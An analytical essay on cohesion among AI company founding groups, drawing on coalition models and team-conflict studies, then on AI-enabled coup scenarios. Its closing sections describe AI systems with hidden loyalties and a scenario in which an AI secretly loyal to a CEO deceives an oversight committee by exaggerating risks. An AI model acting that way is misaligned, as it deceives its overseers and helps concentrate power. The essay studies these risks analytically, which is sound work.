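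Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether working at Anthropic makes it better or worse. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit and Hubinger chose voice. Coxon decided to leave the industry, so a better offer from a competitor can't explain his resignation. That makes it better evidence than most of the founders' departures that someone will give up a well-paid job in AI over how a company is using its power.

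His resignation shows that people who joined Anthropic partly for its caution can reach very different conclusions about what caution requires, though it was not a split, because he had no part in running the company. The founders could be just as divided in private, but they have more to lose by saying so, and they can try to change the company's policy before they consider leaving.

Coxon's resignation does not seem to have led many others to leave. Hubinger could criticise the industry openly and keep his job, so others who shared the concern may have felt less need to resign.

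### The case against founder control

Many critics object on behalf of shareholders, who can buy the stock but can't outvote the founders. The complaint applies beyond AI. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors also knew the terms before they bought.

A better argument is that the founders' cohesion could be bad for everyone else. Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day kill billions of people, yet four founders can direct the largest block of votes and no outsider can remove them from the group. They chose one another, left OpenAI together and have become very rich together. If they share a mistaken belief about what is safe, their cohesion makes each of them less likely to stop the company from acting on it. A group that argued more and occasionally lost a member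 might notice the mistake sooner.

Critics doubt that the trust can provide the independent check it is supposed to. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped select the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Daniela Amodei sits on the board committee that handles nominations and governance. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but Anthropic is using an exemption.

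Anthropic replies that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that investors might otherwise push the company to put profit before safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes this as the company's main defence of its unusual structure. Anthropic can point to sales it gave up by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, and by choosing not to build image and video generators. It can also point out that the trust, not the founders, has the right to elect most of the board.

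These examples are good evidence that the founders have sometimes put other aims ahead of revenue. But they made those decisions before they had the special share, so they could evidently resist investors without it. The reply also mainly concerns outside pressure. If all seven founders agreed on something dangerous, the main formal check would be the directors chosen by the trust, who would have to act against them and probably most of the staff.

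## What coalition models and experiments say about size and power

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the vote that controls the company, so in principle they could overrule the other three on everything. Political scientists and economists have long studied when a majority would do this, and whether its members would then be safe from one another. Most of their work is about parliaments and dictatorships, and several of its assumptions don't hold for companies, but the models are simple enough to apply to a small group of founders.

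### Riker and the smallest winning coalition

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that people build coalitions just large enough to win. Suppose seven people can divide $100 million by majority vote. Four of them can outvote the rest and take $25 million each, instead of the roughly $14.3 million each would get from an equal split among all seven. Adding a fifth member would cut each share to $20 million without making the four any more certain to win.

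Riker's prediction that coalitions will be just large enough to win assumes a fixed prize and members who know how everyone will vote. He expected larger coalitions where people were less sure of their support, since a coalition with no votes to spare loses if one member defects. He also expected a coalition that had beaten all its opponents to break up, because it had nobody left to take anything from. He used this to explain why the alliances that won the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars didn't last.

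OpenAI's removal of Altman is weak evidence for Riker's prediction that winning coalitions will be no larger than they need to be. Four directors voted him out, exactly the number required, but the only other directors were Altman himself and Brockman, so the four had no fifth supporter to leave out.

Anthropic fits Riker's argument less well, since no four of its seven founders have pushed out the other three. The most likely reason is that the argument is better suited to dividing a fixed prize than to building a company, whose value can fall when founders leave. Four founders can't take the others' shares, and even if they could, they would gain only if the company kept more than four-sevenths (57%) of its value. Losing three founders in 2021 could easily have reduced Anthropic's value below that level.

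### Supporters who are easy to replace

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow looked at the problem from the leader's side in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). To keep power, a leader needs the support of a *winning coalition*, which he picks from a larger pool of eligible people called the *selectorate*. A challenger who replaces him also needs a coalition, but he can pick it from the whole pool and can't credibly promise a lasting place to the people who helped him. A supporter who changes sides therefore has only about a W/S chance of keeping a place in the new coalition, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate.

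Take a supporter who expects $10 million a year for ten years from a leader who needs five people:

| People who could fill the five places | Chance of a place under the challenger | Expected income under the challenger | What the challenger must offer up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | $50 million | More than $50 million |
| 500 | 1% | $1 million | More than $99 million |

The supporter in the second row earns no more than the one in the first, but she is much harder to win over. Leaders are therefore safest when they need few people and could replace any of them. (The example leaves out the risk that the challenge fails, which would make her more cautious still.)

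xAI's co-founders were about as replaceable as founders get, so the theory predicts that they would be loyal. In one sense they were, because there is no sign that any of them tried to remove Musk. Yet all eleven left. The theory treats a place in the coalition as the only good job available, while xAI's founders could go to OpenAI or start an investment fund. Being replaceable may explain why nobody rebelled, but it gave nobody a reason to stay.

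OpenAI in 2023 was almost the reverse. Altman needed most of the staff, so W was close to S, and in the theory, people in that position have little reason to fear a new leader. Nearly all the staff backed him anyway. However, a challenger in the theory competes by offering rewards. OpenAI's directors had none to offer, and they had put a lucrative share sale at risk.

A leader who fears betrayal also has a reason to pass over the most capable people. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, Egorov and Sonin (2026) write that a dictator's wish to survive can explain common patterns such as appointing loyalists to jobs that require competence. The head of an AI company suffers the consequences sooner than most dictators do, since anyone can compare the company's models with its competitors'.

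### Groups that no faction can safely purge

Riker's model ends when the winners divide the prize. "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies", by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), models what the winners would do to one another next. A 2007 draft of the paper assumes that no institutions can make political promises binding, so every ally has the commitment problem that Brockman and Sutskever saw in Musk's plan.

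Each person in the model has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can permanently expel everyone else. Members divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, so each wants to stay in and wants the others who stay to have as little power as possible. They also look ahead and won't join a purge if they would be expelled next.

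A *self-enforcing coalition* is a group in which no subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would itself be safe from further expulsions. The search for these groups starts with the smallest. One person is safe, but two people with unequal power are not, because the stronger has more than half the power and expels the weaker.

Suppose three people have power 3, 4 and 5. Expelling someone takes more than half the total of 12, which any two of them have together but nobody has alone. Riker's rule would pick the two weakest, whose combined power of 7 makes them the smallest winning coalition. But the weakest person can see that once the strongest is gone, the remaining partner will expel him too. In every other pair, the weaker member would also be expelled next, so no pair forms and all three stay.

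| Power of each member | Power needed to expel the rest | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 6 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 11 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | More than 7.5 | 8 |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | More than 12.5 | 3, 8 and 10 |

When a member with power 10 joins the original three, the three hold 12 of the 22 units of power. They can expel him, and they know they will be safe afterwards. He can't save himself by recruiting one or two of them, because they would have at most 9 units between them and he could then expel them. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of this work, gives general conditions under which the most powerful people end up outside the ruling group.

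The member with ten units of power would do better with less. If he could permanently give up eight of them, the four members would have 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. The smallest safe majority would then be the members with 2, 3 and 4, who would expel the member with 5. Brockman and Sutskever made roughly this kind of offer in 2017, when they told Musk they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire.

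If the strength of the strongest member of the original trio rises from 5 to 8, the trio collapses, because that member now has more than half the total strength and can rule alone. Adding a fourth member with strength 10 makes the member with strength 8 safe to work with again, since neither of them has a majority in any trio that includes both. They need a third member, and they prefer the one with strength 3 to the one with strength 4 because a weaker partner takes a smaller share.

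xAI is the simplest case to compare with this model. If Musk's money, computers and legal control gave him more than half of the power, the model predicts that he would end up alone, and he did. But it predicts that he would have expelled the others at once, since nothing stopped him. They went over about 20 months, and several seem to have left by choice. A leader who needs people's work has a reason to keep them even when he doesn't need their support, and the model leaves this out.

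### Why three and seven are stable

When members have nearly equal power but no two have exactly the same amount, a group is unstable if some majority of its members would form a group of a stable size.

| Members | Possible size of a majority | A stable size among these | Is the group stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 2 | None | Yes |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 | No |
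| 5 | 3 or 4 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 4, 5 or 6 | None | Yes |

In this model, half the members of a group of two, four or six can hold a majority of the power, because one half always has slightly more power than the other. The next stable size is 15, and each later size is twice the previous one plus one.

A group of seven is therefore safe only while it stays at seven. If one member dies or resigns, three of the remaining six will have slightly more than half of the power and can safely expel the other three. A single departure can reduce the group from seven members to three, even if nobody's opinion of anyone has changed.

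Acemoglu and his co-authors concluded in 2006 that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. In ancient Rome, Caesar and Pompey shared power with Crassus, and within five years of his death they were at war with each other. This is only one example, and they had other reasons to fight.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) also singles out groups of three, but by studying which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to replace them. Under cautious assumptions about how voters judge a change, the rules that survive include dictatorship, majority rule among three people, and rules under which one person can act only with the agreement of at least one partner. In two of the settings the paper covers, these are the only rules that survive, which would rule out a vote of four in seven like the one among Anthropic's founders.

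### Why a matching number proves little

Anthropic has seven founders, and in the model a group of seven is stable when its members are nearly equal. This match is weak evidence for the model because seven stops being stable if the assumptions change a little.

If members have exactly equal power and an expulsion takes more than half of the total, a pair is stable because neither member can expel the other. A trio is unstable because two members can expel the third and then be safe from each other. A group of four is stable because expelling anyone would take three members, who would not be safe together. The stable sizes are different if members are nearly equal but an expulsion takes more than 70% of the power.

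| Members' power | Power needed to expel | Stable sizes up to eight |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | More than 50% | 1, 3, 7 |
| Exactly equal | More than 50% | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Nearly equal | More than 70% | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |

Every group size up to eight, except six, is stable in at least one version in the table. Someone who chose the version after seeing the company could therefore explain almost any group that held together.

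It isn't obvious how to define power at Anthropic, and the model's prediction for the seven founders depends on the definition. If power means the founders' votes on how to cast the controlling share, they all have equal power, and the model predicts that four will expel the other three. If it means influence over what the company does, Dario Amodei probably has the most, and nobody knows whether the others are close enough in influence for the table to apply.

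OpenAI's board shows that a model can predict a split correctly and still leave out important sources of power. Six directors had one vote each, and with exactly equal power the model predicts that four will expel the other two, which is what happened. It also predicts that the four will then be safe, but three of them lost their seats because staff and Microsoft had power that a count of directors' votes leaves out.

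DeepMind counts against the model more directly. Suleyman went on leave in 2019, which left a pair of founders, and under the model an unequal pair should break up. Hassabis and Legg were still working together years later. A reasonable defence is that Google could overrule both of them, so neither could expel the other. But then the result depends heavily on who is counted as a member of the group and how much power each person is assumed to have. A fair test would require someone to record both before the group split or held, and nobody seems to have done this for an AI company.

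### What companies have that the models leave out

In these models, someone who loses their place in a coalition gets nothing and disappears, but Dario Amodei left OpenAI and built its main competitor. People who have somewhere to go have less reason to fear expulsion, and their colleagues have more reason to hesitate before expelling them. A group can also lose members it wanted to keep. A generous offer from Meta could turn a stable group of seven into an unstable group of six without any plot inside the company.

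Courts also enforce many of the promises founders make to one another. A founder usually keeps her vested shares when she is fired, so her colleagues can't simply divide them up. Anthropic's founders can reportedly remove a fellow founder from the voting group only for cause, a protection that nobody has in the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models the opposite extreme, in which every promise is binding. Once a coalition signs an agreement, it acts as a single player, and nobody reopens the division of the gains. According to the paper, the results would probably change materially if members could renegotiate their shares later. Companies fall somewhere between the two extremes. A court can make a company honour a share grant, but it can't make a chief executive listen to a co-founder he no longer trusts. Most of OpenAI's quarrels were about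 promises of the second kind.

The models also assume that people want power or money for themselves. A founder who cares mainly about the mission might accept a smaller share to keep a brilliant colleague, which makes a purge less likely. But she might also help remove a colleague she thinks is dangerous, even if she expects to lose her own place as a result. At least one of the directors who dismissed Altman seems to have been willing to lose the whole company, a choice that can't occur in a model where everyone protects their own position.

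The models are more useful for their reasoning than for their numbers. In them, the strongest member isn't always the safest, a weak member may survive because nobody fears him, and losing one member can change everyone else's calculations. All of this could be true of a company, even one that never has a stable size.

### What happens when powerful people work together

Angus Hildreth and Cameron Anderson, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied whether people who are used to having power can work with each other at all. In *Powerful People Underperform When They Work Together* (2016), they summarise experiments with more than a thousand students and executives.

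In one experiment, researchers randomly made some students leaders and others workers. Each leader judged a worker's performance and decided the worker's pay, while a control group worked together as equals. The researchers then formed groups of three from people who had played the same role and asked each group to design a new product. Independent judges rated the leaders' groups the least creative. Because the roles were assigned at random, the difference can't come from leaders having been more stubborn to begin with.

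Even very little power was enough to produce such effects. In a version described by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the pairs spent five minutes building a tower from toothpicks and sweets. The high-power students later argued more, shared less information and had more trouble agreeing.

Hildreth and Anderson also tested 158 managers at a large health-care company. They put the four most powerful in one group, the next four in another, and so on, and asked each group to agree on which of four candidates to hire for a senior job. Only 46% of the most powerful groups agreed, compared with 86% of the least powerful.

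The gap is large, but the study can't have had many groups. Dividing 158 managers into fours gives about 39 groups, or about 13 at each of the three levels of power if the researchers divided them evenly. The percentages would then fit 6 of 13 groups agreeing at the top and 12 of 14 at the bottom. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about one time in twenty. Senior managers may also differ from junior ones in age, confidence or how often they have hired people. *Failure at the top*, the full paper, partly addresses those differences with another experiment, in which students randomly given power were also less likely to reach agreement in a difficult negotiation.

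Video recordings suggested that the powerful groups did badly because their members fought over who should be in charge, paid less attention to the task and shared less of what they knew. But powerful people did better than anyone else when they worked alone or on tasks that needed little coordination.

OpenAI's failed talks in 2017 resemble these groups, since Musk and Altman were both used to running things and both wanted to be chief executive. Anthropic's founders don't fit as neatly, but most of them came from research and may never have been used to giving orders the way Musk was.

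The experiments provide little evidence about how long a group lasts. The managers were role-playing, so they lost nothing if they failed to agree, while deadlocked founders could lose a company. Founders also choose one another, and can learn over years whom to defer to on which subject. The results are probably most relevant to a new group whose members have all been in charge somewhere else and haven't settled who leads this one.

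Nathanael Fast, a management researcher at the University of Southern California, suggested to the *Review* that reminding such a group of a shared goal might reduce competition for status, though nobody had tested this at the time. OpenAI's unusually ambitious shared goal did not prevent its quarrel in 2017.

### Unequal power inside a team

There is little good evidence that giving one person much more power than the rest stops people used to power from fighting over who leads. *Why and how power disparity harm team performance* cites meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) in which teams with more unequal power did worse overall, mainly because they had more conflict. It also cites a study of 75 teams in which unequal power went with more personal conflict. Members with less power may think the arrangement is unfair and start to question how the others use the team's resources.

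Hays, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that the effect of power differences on a team depends on status. They define status as the respect people get from others, and power as control over resources. If respect is also very unequal, they expect differences in power to make people hide what they know and to hurt the team. If members respect one another about equally, they expect a clear difference in power to reduce this hiding and help the team.

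Anthropic may have the better combination, because its founders own nearly equal stakes and seem to regard one another as peers, but one of them is clearly the chief executive. Hassabis and Legg had a similar arrangement at DeepMind. At Thinking Machines Lab, Zoph lost authority and then asked for more of it, which suggests that he no longer accepted his position. These are an outsider's guesses about respect, though, and it's easy to find mutual respect in a group you already know stayed together.

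### Which kinds of conflict break groups

Founders can disagree about a model's design without disliking each other. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) calls this *task conflict* and separates it from *relationship conflict*, which is about personalities and values, and *process conflict*, which is about who should do what. De Wit first published the analysis, which pools 116 studies covering 8,880 groups, with Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn in 2012.

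The table shows correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means groups with more of that conflict had less of the outcome.

| Outcome | Task conflict | Relationship conflict | Process conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.00 | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Trust | −0.45 | −0.53 | −0.59 |
| Commitment | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.54 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

Relationship conflict is much more closely linked to cohesion than to performance. Based on the squared correlations, it could account for about 19% of the variation between groups in cohesion but under 3% in performance. A leading group can therefore be close to breaking up while the company still does well, and outsiders who judge the company by its products may not notice.

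The correlation between task conflict and cohesion averages zero, but it ranged from strongly positive in some settings to strongly negative in others. It was more negative where task conflict and personal conflict tended to occur together, as they often do. The figure for process conflict and cohesion comes from only three studies. None of these correlations shows which came first, and a group that is already falling apart will probably quarrel more about everything.

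The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.21 among teams below top management. Among top management teams it was slightly positive, at 0.09, though the true figure could be zero. Arguing about strategy is part of a leader's job, so task conflict may do less harm in top teams. Relationship conflict was bad for performance at both levels.

Researchers have changed their minds about task conflict more than once. A 2003 meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and performance, while de Wit's larger one found almost none. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun pooled the still larger body of research available since then and again found a negative relationship. They also found that *status conflict*, meaning fights over members' relative position, was associated with worse performance, which fits Hildreth and Anderson's recordings.

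Mullen and Copper found that cohesion helped performance mainly through commitment to the task. Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003) used newer methods in *Cohesion and performance in groups* and found that members' liking for one another and pride in the group also mattered. Cohesion was more closely linked to how a team behaved and how efficiently it worked than to its final results, and the link was stronger where members depended heavily on each other's work. The few people who run an AI company have to work closely together, but their results also depend on chips, money and hundreds of other staff.

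OpenAI's 2020 split fits the research on conflict fairly well. It involved task conflict over how to release and sell models. But Dario Amodei blames distrust for his exit, and Sutskever recalled a dispute over who should run research, which is a conflict over process and status. If either of them is right, the disagreement about AI became much harder to live with once it also concerned the people involved.

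## What carries over to a small group controlling powerful AI

Whoever won a dispute at these companies still needed people to do the work. Altman needed OpenAI's researchers, and even Musk, who could stay in charge without his co-founders, had to replace them. Powerful AI might remove that need, which is the main reason to doubt that a group controlling it would behave like company founders.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

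*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove a dictator's need for human cooperation. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, so he has to keep enough of them on his side. If AI outperformed the best human experts and robots could do physical work, he could replace all these people with systems that obey only him, and a strike would achieve little. He could also replace the allies who helped him take power.

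They expect something similar inside AI companies. Many employees can use the newest models today because their work requires it. As models become more dangerous, a company has good security reasons to restrict access, but its chief executive may be able to insist on an exception. Once AI can do the research, most employees no longer need access. A few executives could then direct a huge AI workforce and hide its capabilities from everyone else.

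In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview, Davidson said that a military government in Ghana handed back power because too much of society was unwilling to cooperate. With good enough AI, the government might have replaced the people who refused. He also described Naunihal Singh's theory in *Seizing Power* that a coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to, since nobody wants to be on the losing side. A minority can therefore win by looking as though it has already won. OpenAI's directors failed to give that impression in 2023. Within a day of dismissing Altman they were asking for his help, and staff had good reason to expect him back.

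The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems differed from one another as much as people do. Davidson replied that 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A better objection is that the systems may not be loyal to one person, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. The Forethought study accepts this but raises the concern that leaders would have the motive and authority to demand obedience, especially in an emergency.

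AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* puts the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over, and higher if small groups count too. In the scenario, one company is far ahead, and developers can give an AI the goals they want, but nobody can reliably check which goals it has. The chief executive then can't tell whether the AI is loyal to him or only using him. He would have good reason to keep some human allies to watch it, so AI may not replace a ruler's closest supporters as soon as it can do their jobs.

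### The inference from companies, step by step

The closest published arguments use the AI companies to show something else. AI Futures Project quotes Sutskever's 2017 email as evidence that OpenAI's founders themselves feared a dictatorship. That shows they took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show whether people who already had such AI would stay together. The argument that they would not has four steps:

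1. The founders of AI companies shared a mission and expected to control AGI.
2. Many of these groups split.
3. A group that really controlled AGI would face the same pressures more strongly.
4. So it would probably split too.

The first step is true of OpenAI's founders in 2017, who argued in writing about who would control AGI, and probably of Anthropic's founders. It is much weaker for the other companies. xAI's eleven co-founders had no control to share, DeepMind's founders sold theirs to Google, and there is no good evidence that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab expected to control AGI.

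This leaves little support for the second step. The two companies that fit the argument best are OpenAI, whose leading group split in 2018, 2020 and 2023, and Anthropic, whose founders have all stayed. Thinking Machines Lab very likely split too, but perhaps over ordinary matters.

Whether the conclusion follows also depends on how long the group has to last. OpenAI has had three breaks in its eleven years. If breaks came at random at that rate, a group would have a 58% chance of going two years without one, which might be long enough to seize power. Keeping power for decades is harder. Even with a 3% chance of splitting each year, a group would have a 47% chance of lasting 25 years and a 5% chance of lasting a century. But the risk could fall over time, because members could use their power to make later splits much more difficult.

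### Whether the pressures would be stronger

Someone who leaves an AI company takes most of her skills with her. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Apple is suing OpenAI over confidential information that OpenAI allegedly extracted from people it wanted to hire, but researchers still move between companies. But someone who left a group with far better AI than anyone else would lose access to that AI. Her skill at training models would also be of little use if AI trained them better. And she would know enough to threaten her former colleagues, who might not let her go. These obstacles make a breakaway less likely, but they would not settle the disagreement that made her want to leave.

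Losing a dispute at an AI company has usually been quite comfortable. Sutskever lost in 2023 and still owned a stake worth billions. People who lose a power struggle inside a dictatorship may go to prison or die, which should discourage them from starting one. But the same fear can make them strike first. Suppose a member thinks there is a chance p that a colleague will expel her if she does nothing. She could try to expel him first, with a chance q of success. Losing costs her L either way, and moving against him costs her an extra c, perhaps because he is useful to her. On average, waiting costs her pL and striking costs (1 − q)L + c, so she strikes if

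(p + q − 1)L > c.

If p is 30%, q is 80% and c is $100 million, she waits when losing would cost her $500 million, because the left side is only $50 million. If losing would mean prison, and she would pay $10 billion to avoid it, the left side is $1 billion and she strikes, although she trusts him no less than before. But if q were only 60%, p and q would add up to less than 1, and higher stakes would make her more determined to wait. The threat of ruin therefore makes a group more likely to split only if surprise attacks usually work. AI could make them work more often, since one member might take over the group's systems without anyone's help.

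Outside threats, by contrast, should help hold the group together for a time. Until it had secured its power, the group would have governments and competitors to fear, and might put off its quarrels. But competition was already fierce when OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab split internally, so this effect may be modest. It would also end once the group had won, which is when Riker expected winning coalitions to fall apart.

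Secrecy could hold conspirators together, because each can expose the others. AI Futures Project suggests that a small group might be more likely than one person to seize power, since more conspirators have more ways to attack and leave fewer people to blow the whistle. But it adds that powerful AI could largely remove the need for human allies, and that many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like takeovers by one person than by a small group. Secrets that members keep from each other are more dangerous to the group. The Forethought study warns that company leaders could build AI with hidden loyalties. A member of the group could do the same to her partners, and their shared AI might then give everyone else bad advice at the decisive moment. Even if no member had done this, the members would find that hard to prove.

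Courts currently enforce many of the promises founders make to each other. A group that had seized a state would have no court above it, so the commitment problem that worried Brockman and Sutskever would be worse. But AI might provide a substitute for courts. The Forethought study recommends that military AI take orders only through several officials, so that no single person can use it to stage a coup. A controlling group could adopt a similar rule, with systems that act only when, say, five of its seven members agree. This would be more reliable than most contracts if the members could verify that the systems worked this way. Otherwise, they would still have to trust each other's word. They would find it easiest to agree on such a rule before anyone knew who would gain from breaking it.

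A much larger prize makes any fixed penalty for betrayal a weaker deterrent, as the earlier example of Musk's promise showed. But people also have less reason to fight over money once they all have more than they can spend, since a seventh of an enormous fortune would buy much the same life as half of it. Disagreements about what the AI should do may be harder to settle. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were close to accepting their financial terms but drew back over control. A bigger prize would therefore probably mean fewer quarrels about shares and more about who decides.

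### How much AI companies still need their staff

Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, predicts that researchers will become more powerful as AI does. It cites a technologist's earlier remark that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, so a company might not survive losing its best staff. It also cites the 2023 revolt at OpenAI and the companies that former employees have founded. The argument described 2023 well, but researchers were powerful because their skills were scarce, and AI that can do research makes those skills less scarce.

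OpenAI has tried to measure how far its own research depends on people. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task with some independence.) The company published a second study in November under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

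| How long the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models might not explain all of the rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher said they would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. By that estimate, if 40% of the staff quit, the rest could do about as much with agents as the full team could without them.

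Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The evaluation organisation METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase.

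Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies for the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, and labour would have to rise four to nine times. Cotra puts the gain at roughly ten times today, because each new discovery takes more work than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

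People still do some essential work. At OpenAI, they set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. In the six months before the September report, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. For a while, the people who do those tasks could be harder to replace than ever, even as most of their colleagues become easier to replace. A leader would then need to satisfy a few dozen people instead of several hundred.

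This may not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has written that each version of Claude could be built by the previous one "without human involvement" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

### The November 2023 letter with an AI workforce

Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 23 did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return. Cotra's model gives a rough idea of how much research those 23 could have done with better AI if everyone else had left. The table assumes that all employees were equally useful for research and that the company kept the same computing power.

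| How fast each person works | Labour available, compared with all 770 in 2023 | Speed of research, compared with all 770 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2023 | 3% | 17% |
| 10 times faster | 30% | 55% |
| 33 times faster | 99% | 99% |

The real figures would be lower, since 23 people who happened not to sign would lack many of the skills the company needed. Even so, the signatories clearly had more leverage in 2023, when they could threaten to end OpenAI's research, than in the second row, where they could only slow it by about half.

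That comparison leaves out competitors. If the signatories had moved to Microsoft and used equally good AI there, they would have worked ten times faster too, and OpenAI would still have had about 3% as much labour as its new rival. To keep up, OpenAI would have needed AI that sped people up about 32 times as much as Microsoft's did. A letter like this would therefore keep much of its force while several companies have similar models, but would lose most of that force at a company whose internal models were far better than anything its staff could use elsewhere.

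Fewer people might sign, too. An employee who suspects that AI could soon do her job has more reason to let others sign first, and in Granovetter's model a little extra caution can keep a letter from getting past its first few signatures.

The outcome would also have depended on whose orders the AI followed. If it had obeyed whoever the board appointed, the directors would have had practical as well as formal control. Emmett Shear could have kept much of the research going without the staff, and Altman might well have stayed out. If it had obeyed Altman personally, dismissing him would have changed very little. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes something close to the second case. Company boards were not designed or tested for governing political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them.

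Either side would still have needed Microsoft's computers. An AI workforce can't resign, but it stops working if someone cuts off its data centres. As companies come to depend less on staff, their leaders may therefore most need the support of the suppliers of computing power and the governments that could shut them down. A group that owned its data centres and controlled the government would not face that check.

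### Rivals or a single ruler

When a fragile group breaks up, control can spread among rivals or end up entirely with one person. These outcomes affect everyone else very differently, and the company cases include examples of both.

| Break | Inside the company | In the industry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever stayed without Musk | Musk started xAI five years later |
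| OpenAI, 2020 | Altman stayed without Amodei's group | Anthropic became a major rival |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman returned, and three directors who had opposed him left | Sutskever and Murati later started companies |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025–26 | Murati stayed without four co-founders | They joined larger companies |
| xAI, 2024–26 (few clear disagreements) | Musk was the only founder left | Most went elsewhere, but started no comparable rival |

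Control inside the companies mostly passed to fewer people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the 2023 crisis. He admitted that he couldn't see what was happening behind the scenes, and Altman still answers to a board. But the broad pattern doesn't depend on his account, because the people who lost these disputes usually left and the winners kept control of the company.

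Across the industry, the same splits often spread power instead, because people who left could start or strengthen a competitor. They had scarce skills, investors willing to pay for computing power, and courts that protected their shares and their freedom. A group with decisive control of AI could take away all three. Splits would then concentrate power inside the group without creating a rival outside it, as happened at xAI. If OpenAI alone had controlled AGI in 2020, Amodei's group might have been unable to start or join a competitor.

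A split might still divide control if members already held separate parts of it. If one commanded the military systems and another the data centres, neither could easily expel the other, and a split could leave two powers instead of one. This would preserve some balance, but the two sides might fight with weapons, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete with products. Rules can also discourage concentration. Anthropic's founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the group, although that rule needs courts to enforce it.

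One person could also take over without a visible split. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the government creates a committee to oversee the leading AI company, and its members make decisions by voting. Some of them consider seizing more power, but the AI, which is secretly loyal to the chief executive, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. No one resigns or is expelled, so anyone counting departures would think the committee was cohesive long after its members had stopped sharing control.
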